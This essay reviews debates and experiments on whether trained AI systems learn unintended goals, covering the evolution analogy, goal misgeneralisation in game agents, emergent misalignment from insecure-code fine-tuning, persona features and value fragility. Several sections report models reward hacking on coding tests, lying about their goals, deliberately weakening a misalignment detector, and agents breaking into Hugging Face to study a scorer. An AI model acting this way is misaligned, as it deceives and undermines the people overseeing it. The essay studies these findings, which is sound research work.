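The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that the evolution analogy shows that training a system to do something does not guarantee that it will do it in unfamiliar situations. He denies that the analogy shows how difficult alignment is. Natural selection was not aimed at making people maximise their fitness in a world with contraceptives, whereas developers do want AI systems to behave well in new situations. They can observe a model in a wide range of settings, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape it in much finer detail than natural selection shaped people, use tools that partly reveal what happens inside the network, and train against a general desire for power, which natural selection rewarded.

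Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misstated the chapter. On Gillen's reading, the evolution analogy and the book's examples from AI show only that the relation between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. They concern a single run of the training algorithm, in which nobody checks the results and makes changes. The chapter then adds that some of these complications are hard to spot or fix, and that some may not appear until a system has reflected on its goals, corrected itself or built other AI systems. The claim that developers cannot remove all the complications depends on these further premises. Gillen quotes the book's concession that the slogan would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies" if every complication were visible early and easy to solve.

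Gillen's version of the argument is more careful than the one MacAskill attacked, but it relies less on evolution. Being able to inspect a model and try again may not make a single training run predictable, but it greatly affects whether developers can spot and fix problems. Gillen allows that MacAskill's points could be about spotting and fixing problems, and answers that the strange behaviour of language models shows present methods are not working well. That evidence comes from AI and has to stand without the analogy to evolution. He also notes that the chapter gives only brief support for the claim that complications are hard to spot, and none for the claim that they are hard to fix.

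Evolution does show how a complication can stay hidden. An observer who studied people 50,000 years ago would have found that their desire for sex regularly led to children. No test using the technology of the time could have separated the two, but the observer could have asked people whether they would like sex without children if that were possible. Developers can similarly test a model by describing or simulating technology that does not exist yet, though the model may say one thing and do another, or may recognise the test.

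Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has defended the book against a similar list of objections from a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. Harms agrees that developers can anticipate new situations and calls this an important difference that offers some hope. But he doubts that AI companies are doing this enough, or that doing it would be sufficient. He imagines an uploaded human mind that alters itself until it wants only to work as an accountant and accumulate money. He claims that almost none of a language model's training deals with how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' past dealt with condoms. This probably overstates the similarity, because language models are at least trained on fiction and philosophy about uploaded minds.

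Bentham's Bulldog also argued that natural selection would have produced organisms that explicitly cared about fitness if it had selected for them, but it selected for fit organisms instead. Harms answers that reinforcement learning also selects only for behaviour. Human developers can try to find out what a system cares about, but they need some way to tell whether they have succeeded.

### What corresponds to a liking for sweetness?

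The third row of the table is also open to dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models have nothing like human desires. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by correcting mistakes before they kill. For example, an animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry. Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. He argues that a language model has no drives of its own towards survival or dominance, because it doesn't have to keep itself alive and takes its goals from the user's prompt.

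Bentham's Bulldog made a similar point by asking which part of an AI system's behaviour corresponds to liking sex. Harms replied with a list of behaviours that were associated with good results in training but would be bad as ultimate goals. They include being polite, telling people what they want to hear, ending a response with a question and getting people to press the "like" button. He also described ChatGPT's refusal to supply copyrighted song lyrics as a drive produced by training.

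Harms's examples show that training creates lasting tendencies that no user asked for, but not that those tendencies are goals. People who like sweetness will cross town for a cake, and some have put great effort into inventing new sweeteners. By contrast, a model that habitually ends its answers with a question may never do anything to create more opportunities to ask one. The analogy with human desires would be much closer if researchers found a model planning, in a new situation, to get more of something that had merely accompanied good results in training.

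Yudkowsky and Soares also make the argument without mentioning evolution, and Harms thinks critics overlook this version. Suppose developers train an AI system to paint a barn red. It may come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn. Like the maze with the red doors, this example supports premise 2 but not, by itself, premise 3.

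### Bear fat with honey and salt

The book illustrates unpredictability with a story about aliens who visit Earth before anyone has invented ice cream. They know a lot about human evolution, so they can work out that people will like food rich in fat, sugar and salt. But raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers likewise could not say what an AI would choose if it controlled the future, even if they knew its training in detail.

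In late 2025, a blogger served rendered bear fat with honey and salt flakes at a writers' residency. About ten people came, and six of them scored both the bear fat and ice cream out of ten. Both averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave them the same score. The tasters were volunteers, the food was a novelty, and they were comparing it with their memory of ice cream, so this is weak evidence of what most people would like, but it suggests that the aliens' guess was not a bad one.

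Yudkowsky objected that the snack is not popular in supermarkets, and asked why nobody was betting on its commercial success if it was so good. Others replied that bears are dangerous, slow to breed and expensive to feed, whereas cows and sugar crops are easy to farm. Aliens who thought about farming for a few minutes could have ruled out bears. One commenter added that a bowl of pure fat makes people feel sick, while the fat in cream is easier to digest because it is already mixed with water.

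The aliens predicted fairly well what people would enjoy, but they did badly at predicting what people would make in large quantities, which also depends on cost, farming and digestion. The second kind of prediction is closer to what matters for a powerful AI system, because people have to live with the world it creates, whether or not they could have guessed another world that it would have liked.

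It's not clear that ice cream was unpredictable, because nobody with the necessary knowledge tried to predict it. The explanations about cows and digestion came from people who already knew the answer, and it is easy to make a known result look inevitable. One participant suggested that a fairer test would be to use the same reasoning to predict some other fact about the evolved world that the predictor did not already know. The commenter who had offered the explanations thought this was the wrong standard. He argued that people farmed cattle for thousands of years before ice cream was common, so an observer could have updated the prediction along the way. On this view, developers do not need to foresee a system's final goals from the start of training, as long as they notice each change in time to correct it.

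Predictability also depends on how much detail the prediction has to include. The aliens could have predicted that humans would like something sweet and fatty, but probably not that it would be frozen and sold in a cone. If developers could predict an AI system's goals only this well, they would know roughly what it would aim for but could easily miss a feature that people care about. How much that would matter depends on premise 4.

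### What would make the analogy evidence

Ice cream, sucralose and birth control come from the evolution of one species, so they are not three independent cases. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a single case can show. Suppose we begin with no idea how often selection or training produces goals that diverge from its objective. If we then observe divergence in $s$ out of $n$ comparable cases, the estimated probability of divergence in the next case is

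$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Before any cases are observed, the estimate is 1/2. One case of divergence raises it to 2/3, and ten out of ten would raise it to 11/12, or about 92%. The rule assumes that every underlying rate of divergence was equally likely at the start, which is open to the same objection as the counting arguments. It also assumes that the cases are comparable, which Pope denies. Even under these generous assumptions, human evolution alone would not justify near-certainty.

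Dogs are an obvious second case. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and which behaviour to reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and release more oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. If dogs count as a success, one case out of two shows divergence, and the estimate from Laplace's rule returns to 1/2.

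Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that if careful breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the people they bred would probably have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He expects the method to fail eventually, but perhaps only at abilities far beyond ours.

A member of MIRI's staff replied that selection works only on the features that someone or something checks. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against a colour that is conspicuous to humans. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Dogs might not be such a success if they became very powerful. In an imagined scenario in the essay on selective breeding, superintelligent dogs replace people with ideal owners, who play with them more and love them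 better.

So the same animal can count for or against the analogy, depending on how someone defines success. Researchers could avoid this by writing down, before they train a system, the intended goal, the new situations in which they will test it, and how large a departure from the goal would count as divergence. People who know the details of the training could then predict what the system will pursue. If their predictions were usually right across many systems and training methods, that would be evidence against the book's claim that learned goals are practically impossible to predict, while systems often competently pursuing aims that nobody had predicted would be evidence for it.

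Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have made no such commitment. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists cases of AI misbehaviour, including antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok and cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as what to expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that bigotry and cheating are thoroughly human. Both sides can cite the same cases as evidence because neither said in advance what an alien drive would look like.

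Defenders of the book can reply that the most dangerous goals may not be apparent until a system is very capable. That may be true, but it limits what they can infer from bad behaviour in weaker systems as well as from good behaviour. If we would expect roughly the same behaviour from today's systems whether a theory was true or false, then neither Grok's posts nor the politeness of most chatbots is much evidence for or against it.

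## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers who train a system know what they rewarded, and they can choose new situations to test it in. Their experiments therefore involve less guesswork than comparisons with evolution. But people can just as easily explain the results in hindsight, so a result is better evidence for a theory if someone used the theory to predict it. We can also place some trust in an explanation made afterwards if it leads to a new, correct prediction.

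### The moved coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then tested the networks on levels with the coin in random places, the networks still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

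The agent's score in such a test can be misleadingly high, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variation helped further. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was even if its position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level.

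The same remedy worked less well in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner. Somewhat to their surprise, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So a model can keep the wrong goal even when training includes situations where following it isn't best, presumably because the model loses little reward in most of them.

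People had predicted this kind of failure. Hubinger suggested the cheese experiment, and in 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed another maze, in which an agent needs keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

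Which proxy an agent would learn was harder to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The general argument about proxies gives no reason to expect the agent to choose by colour rather than shape.

The researchers did properly test whether the CoinRun agent had learned to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level. They built levels in which the character could walk through the wall, and in all 114 runs that reached the wall, it kept going right. But a second component of the system, used in training to estimate how much reward each situation would lead to, gave its highest estimates when the character stood beside the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The two components had learned different proxies,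 so it is hard to say what goal the system as a whole had learned.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether a failing system is pursuing a goal at all. Let $\tau$ be the path it takes in a new situation. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the system gets little reward and

$$\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)\ >\ \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over the possible goals. The right-hand side is its probability if the system is following some fixed rule $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. In a tiny grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system that walked to where its target used to be was pursuing a goal. For a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere,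 the probability was 0.07. This is a precise version of Dennett's test, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complex environments, so nobody can apply it directly to a chatbot.

### Insecure code

The CoinRun agents learned everything they knew from the game, but a language model already knows a great deal before anyone trains it on a particular task. This can make the effects of that training much stranger.

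In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned the language models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, by training them further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, an assistant answered a request for code with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the models neutral questions unrelated to code. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, recommended fraud as a way to make money and named Hitler as an inspiring figure.

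The effect did not appear in two controls: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. So the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the effect by themselves, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was deceiving the user.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on this work, Evans (2025) compared the insecure-code model with one that the team had trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests but volunteered malicious opinions and advice, so a simple loss of restraint did not explain the result either.

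In the same study, the team also saw misalignment after training on data that wasn't code. They fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers that included some with bad associations, such as 666, and the model gave misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

The team had found the effect by chance. Before publishing it, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are much better evidence of what the researchers expected than their later memories would be, though rating surprise is not the same as making a forecast.

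Evans soon reported further results. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o. The effect also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so post-training did not cause it. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice produced it too. Misaligned answers and insecure code both increased gradually during fine-tuning, so the word "emergent" should not suggest a sudden jump.

He also explained, in line with the persona model, that each example makes the assistant slightly more malicious because it is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than from a helpful one. Being malicious only about code would be enough to fit the examples, but since they all show bad behaviour, none of them trains the assistant to stay good elsewhere. He ended the talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviour rather than discover it through "unhappy accidents".

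### Characters inside the network

If fine-tuning changes the assistant's character, the change might be visible inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity inside a language model into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

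Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched 2.1 million features for the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad examples. They artificially strengthened or weakened these features, a technique called steering, and found ten that had the most control over misaligned answers. The strongest was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad answers. Several of the other features involved sarcasm and satirical bad advice. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, it sometimes wrote in that reasoning about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

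The researchers found the features after the fact, but the features then turned out to be useful for predicting misalignment before it showed up in tests. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already much more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in tests. Misaligned answers appeared when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

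Evans and his colleagues used the same idea to predict that harmless examples could also make a model malicious. If training leads a model to adopt the character its examples suggest, the examples only need to suggest a malicious person. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Evans described fine-tuning a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. None of them named him or mentioned politics. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and to express his political aims. The same method worked with American presidents. These results strongly support the persona model, because a theory that bad examples simply teach bad behaviour would not have predicted them.

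Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models, with between 7 and 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. Steering a single feature in the largest model raised the rate to 62%, while steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably produce misalignment, as it should have if they were its source, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

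A defender of the persona model can reply that answers in the assistant's own voice are evidence about the assistant, while a story about a villain is not. This reply is reasonable, but it is an explanation after the fact. It would be worth testing on stories in which the villain is an AI assistant.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and make a numerical prediction instead. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity to get a central point $c$. They did the same for each of 822 test prompts and measured how far its activity $h$ was from the centre:

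$$\text{distance} = 1 - \cos(h, c)$$

The distance is 0 when the two patterns point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil their answers were. Prompts that had been closer to the centre tended to get more evil answers. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. In the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

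This is a forecast because the distances are measured in the model before fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues grouped the prompts in batches of up to 20 and reported the result from the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, so −0.73 probably overstates how well someone could predict a single answer in advance. The method predicts where misalignment will appear if training causes it, but not which training data will cause it.

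Li and colleagues also found that rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. When they instructed a model to be evil, its answers showed no relation to distance, and they take this as evidence against the persona account. The result counts against a complete change of character that appears equally in every conversation, but a character that comes out more strongly in conversations resembling its training would still fit.

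### Why not learn only the bad habit?

The persona model explains how training could make an assistant generally malicious, but training on insecure code gives it no reason to be malicious about anything other than code. One possible explanation is that general malice is easier to learn than malice limited to code. Evans told Qureshi that an assistant who sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would have a very strange personality, one that hardly ever appears in the text a model learns from.

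Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a network has learned 1,000 characters who are malicious in general for every one who is malicious only about code. Both kinds always write insecure code, so any number of examples of insecure code would leave the ratio at 1,000 to 1. If the generally malicious characters would give an ordinary helpful answer half the time, and the narrow ones always would, each such answer added to the training data halves the ratio. Ten of them bring it to about 1 to 1, and twenty to about 1 to 1,000. Training does not calculate these odds, but the example suggests that broad misalignment should be common when all the data is bad, and should be confined to the context of the bad data when some of the data is good.

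Independent work supports the idea that the broad change is easy to learn. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini using only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than an example to copy. The model still became broadly misaligned, so they suggest that it may already have contained a representation of broad misalignment. Li and colleagues cite Soligo and others (2026), who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task.

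The prediction about mixed data came true in experiments by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip.

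They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the standard questions, either plainly or with an instruction to answer in a template that looked like code.

| Model | Plain questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | Code template, 20% insecure code | Code template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

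A developer who asked only plain questions would have thought these models were safe. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The original 2025 experiment had found no misalignment in that control, but GPT-4.1 showed a significant amount when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

These results are partly what shard theory predicts, since they show tendencies that particular situations trigger. But a code template triggers tendencies that go far beyond code, including praise of Nazis, which no training example had rewarded. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which would combine the two theories.

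Later training on good examples does not reliably remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that was misaligned after training on insecure code and reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could still return when prompts used the code template, even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models in its experiments seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths equalised, the same models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

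### Cheating that spreads

No developer would deliberately train a product to sabotage its users' code. But developers do train models on programming tasks with automatic tests, which a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective in a way the developers did not want.

In June 2025 Wang and colleagues warned that models that learned to cheat in this way might also misbehave in other ways. They had already found that a model trained to cheat on coding problems was more deceptive and sabotaged human oversight more, although it gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions.

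Anthropic reported a larger version of the effect in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned when programming.

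According to the persona model, learning to cheat leads to other misbehaviour because cheating is what a dishonest character would do, so the effect should be weaker when cheating is allowed. Training on insecure code had likewise seemed harmless when the user asked for the code. Anthropic's researchers therefore told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect, presumably because a character who cheats after such a warning is worse than one who cheats without it. The success of inoculation prompting is the persona model's most useful prediction so far, and Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude.

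In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by writing in the answers the tests expected. By the end of training it cheated nearly every time. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law and whether it would use blackmail to stop people from monitoring it. Across separate training runs, models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission to cheat scored much lower, about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

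Inoculation prompting has not always worked. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Anthropic has also reported that longer training on the same examples sometimes weakens the effect. When Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on several sets of bad examples, the misalignment came back in response to instructions that resembled the one used in training, even when they meant the opposite. It came back less often if the model had trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

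Jose and Stastny also reasoned that if telling a model that cheating is acceptable prevents the spread, training it to believe this should too. To test this, they used other language models to help write roughly 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. They trained the model on these documents. When they checked what it had learned, its answers described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea to related tasks, and stayed consistent when challenged. They then trained it on the faulty programming problems.

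The model with the documents became more misaligned than the models without them. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than any of the five ordinary runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.008.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned. Documents did work when they created a new link, between reward hacking and particular ethical views. Models trained on them took on those views when they learned to cheat. So a developer cannot safely use what a model claims to believe to predict how it will respond to further training, even if the model defends that belief under pressure.

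### Loyalty and good behaviour

Most of these experiments were designed to produce bad behaviour, so they show what training can do more than what it usually does. Evans and his colleagues have also tested models that companies have released. In one test, users asked Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Its estimates were lower if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not if the user mentioned investing in Google or OpenAI. Qureshi reports that Evans calls this "value leakage", because an apparent preference affects an answer that the user expects to be objective.

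Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted its model to mislead potential investors, so this looks like a small error of the kind that premise 3 predicts. It is less clear that Claude has a goal of helping Anthropic, because its training might just have led it to associate the company with good news. If it had that goal, it should also favour Anthropic in other situations, for example when recommending software to a business.

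If bad behaviour spreads from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Evans told Qureshi that if someone trained a misaligned model to behave very ethically in one narrow area, he would expect it to behave better in others. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggested the same. They took the model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it on a small amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code. The share of misaligned answers it gave to their standard questions fell to 0.5%, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

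Results may be harder to achieve with released models. Marks and colleagues had hoped that describing well-behaved AI in the training data would improve the finished assistant. But Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, who found that the benefits of this kind of training often do not survive further post-training and do not carry over to more realistic tests.

Evans sees a practical difference between good and bad behaviour, even if both spread equally easily. Almost all of the many ways to be misaligned are bad, whereas developers want a particular kind of good behaviour nearly all the time. If a billion people use a chatbot each month and each has a one in a thousand chance of meeting seriously misaligned behaviour, about a million will meet it. So broadly good character might be easy to produce and still fall short of what developers need.

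### The attack on Hugging Face

Evans suspects that most of what sophisticated models do comes from their personas, but thinks reward hacking may be an exception. A model might have some motivation to score well that never became part of the assistant's character.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

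This motive fits best with a learned concern for scoring, which the behavioural selection model would predict if training had rewarded systems for working out how their tests worked. A model acting like a villain, as in the insecure-code experiments, would have no special interest in a scorer. Random error is a poor explanation because breaking into a company takes many steps that all have to serve the same end.

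That still leaves two possibilities. The agents might have wanted a high score and studied the scorer to get one. Or training might have strengthened a narrower drive to find out how a task is scored, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to collect keys whether or not it could use them. Researchers could tell these apart by giving similar agents a chance to examine the scorer after their score is final, when an agent that wanted only a high score would have no reason to look.

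## Whether learned values contain the kind of error that matters

Experiments like the one in which an agent collects keys it cannot use show that training can produce a goal nobody intended, but that agent wastes only a few seconds in a maze. Premise 4 claims that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values destroys most of what people value. Whether that is plausible depends on how large the error is and which part of human values it affects.

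### A mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky made the classic case in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

His main example is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. It finds one excellent experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nothing is wrong with this by the mind's own standards, but by ours almost everything after the first few replays is a waste.

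Yudkowsky thinks that a mind without the human desire for novelty would not gain it by becoming more intelligent. He argues that an efficient agent needs only limited curiosity. It has a reason to try new options while it might still find a better one, but once the likely gain no longer justifies the effort of searching, the efficient policy is to repeat the best option found so far. He thinks the human desire for a steady supply of novelty, for its own sake, is an accident of evolution.

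He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks some omissions would do less damage than this. In *In Praise of Boredom*, written the same month, he argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few qualities. So a mind could differ from us in many ways and still make a good future, provided it kept the few qualities that matter most.

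Human values overlap, which complicates the boredom example. A mind that lacked boredom but cared about other people's wishes would have a reason to give them variety when they got bored. The bad outcome happens only if the mind ignores their wishes or replaces them with beings who are content with repetition. Yudkowsky doesn't work through such cases in the essay, and refers readers to his earlier posts for the full defence.

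### Complexity and fragility

Values are complex if it takes a lot of information to state them. They are fragile if leaving out one part loses most of their worth. A bank card's PIN is simple but fragile, since it has only four digits and is useless if one is wrong. A large library is complex but not fragile, because it is nearly as useful after losing a book.

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex. He imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog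 and much else, and can't foresee which of these he will need to mention. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Human values are complex, so someone writing them down will probably leave something out. Whether the omission is ruinous depends on how the values combine. Suppose a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten things that people value. A future with nine perfect scores and one zero is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if its worth is their product. With the product, even a future that scores 0.9 on everything is worth about 0.35. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses value as a product of factors in arguing that an ideal future is fragile.

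Neither rule seems right for everything. A world without consciousness may well be worth nothing, however high its other scores, but a world without music would still be good, though poorer. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for errors that affect something the rest depends on.

### Would machine learning leave out the nose?

In 2019, Katja Grace questioned whether a trained system would make errors like those in Yudkowsky's examples. The examples resemble the mistakes of a person writing a description of human values from scratch. Somebody who described a face that way might forget to mention nostrils. But a machine learning system trained on many faces can generate new ones that are slightly imperfect and still very face-like. Grace expected learned values to be similarly close to the real ones. She also thought that a hundred people writing a description for a hundred years might do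 much better than the examples suggest.

The comparison is incomplete because a face generator produces typical faces, while a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. In reply to a later version of Grace's argument, Soares asked for an image that a network scores as most face-like, and doubted that it would look human. Researchers who search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network often get noise and meaningless fine patterns. A critic of Soares answered that the most probable output of a well-known face generator is a normal face.

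Both are right about the procedure they describe. A network asked for a likely face stays close to its training examples, while a search through all possible images for the highest score finds ones the network overrates. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about a system that mostly does what a decent person would probably do than about one that searches a vast range of plans for the one with the highest-rated result.

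In the most popular answer in the comments on Grace's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that "close" has no meaning until someone says how to measure distance. Two sets of values may be close in a network's representation but differ in ways that are disastrous for people. For example, a system that judges only by behaviour could hardly distinguish a world of happy people from a world of unconscious machines that behave just like them.

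Rohin Shah replied that machine learning is good at picking up which things people regard as similar. He blamed its failures with images on data that was too narrow, and expected systems that could also touch and move things to learn concepts much more like ours. Wentworth agreed about concepts such as "tree" but not about values, and doubted that anyone could check whether a system had learned the right measure. He compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, which no engineer would do just because smaller bridges had stayed up. They disagreed partly about how much evidence is enough, since Shah was predicting what would probably happen and Wentworth wanted grounds for confidence beforehand.

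Another commenter accepted Grace's argument for systems that learn an imperfect proxy, but not for deceptive alignment. Training keeps a proxy near the intended goal, because very different behaviour would score badly. A deceptive system behaves well in training whatever its goal is, so training doesn't keep its goal near the intended one. It might understand human faces, or human values, perfectly and still have an unrelated goal.

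The CoinRun experiment also counts against Grace's argument, because the agent learned its goal from experience and still left out the coin, which it could ignore in training without losing any reward. Machine learning can therefore omit something essential, like the nose from a face, when the training data never makes it matter. Human writing describes boredom, grief and friendship in many combinations, so a language model is unlikely to miss these concepts, but it could still fail to acquire them as goals.

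### Understanding values and caring about them

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued in 2023 that language models were evidence against part of the older case. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he distinguishes specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from making an AI system care about those ratings. He claims that MIRI's researchers had presented both tasks as difficult, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to doing the first.

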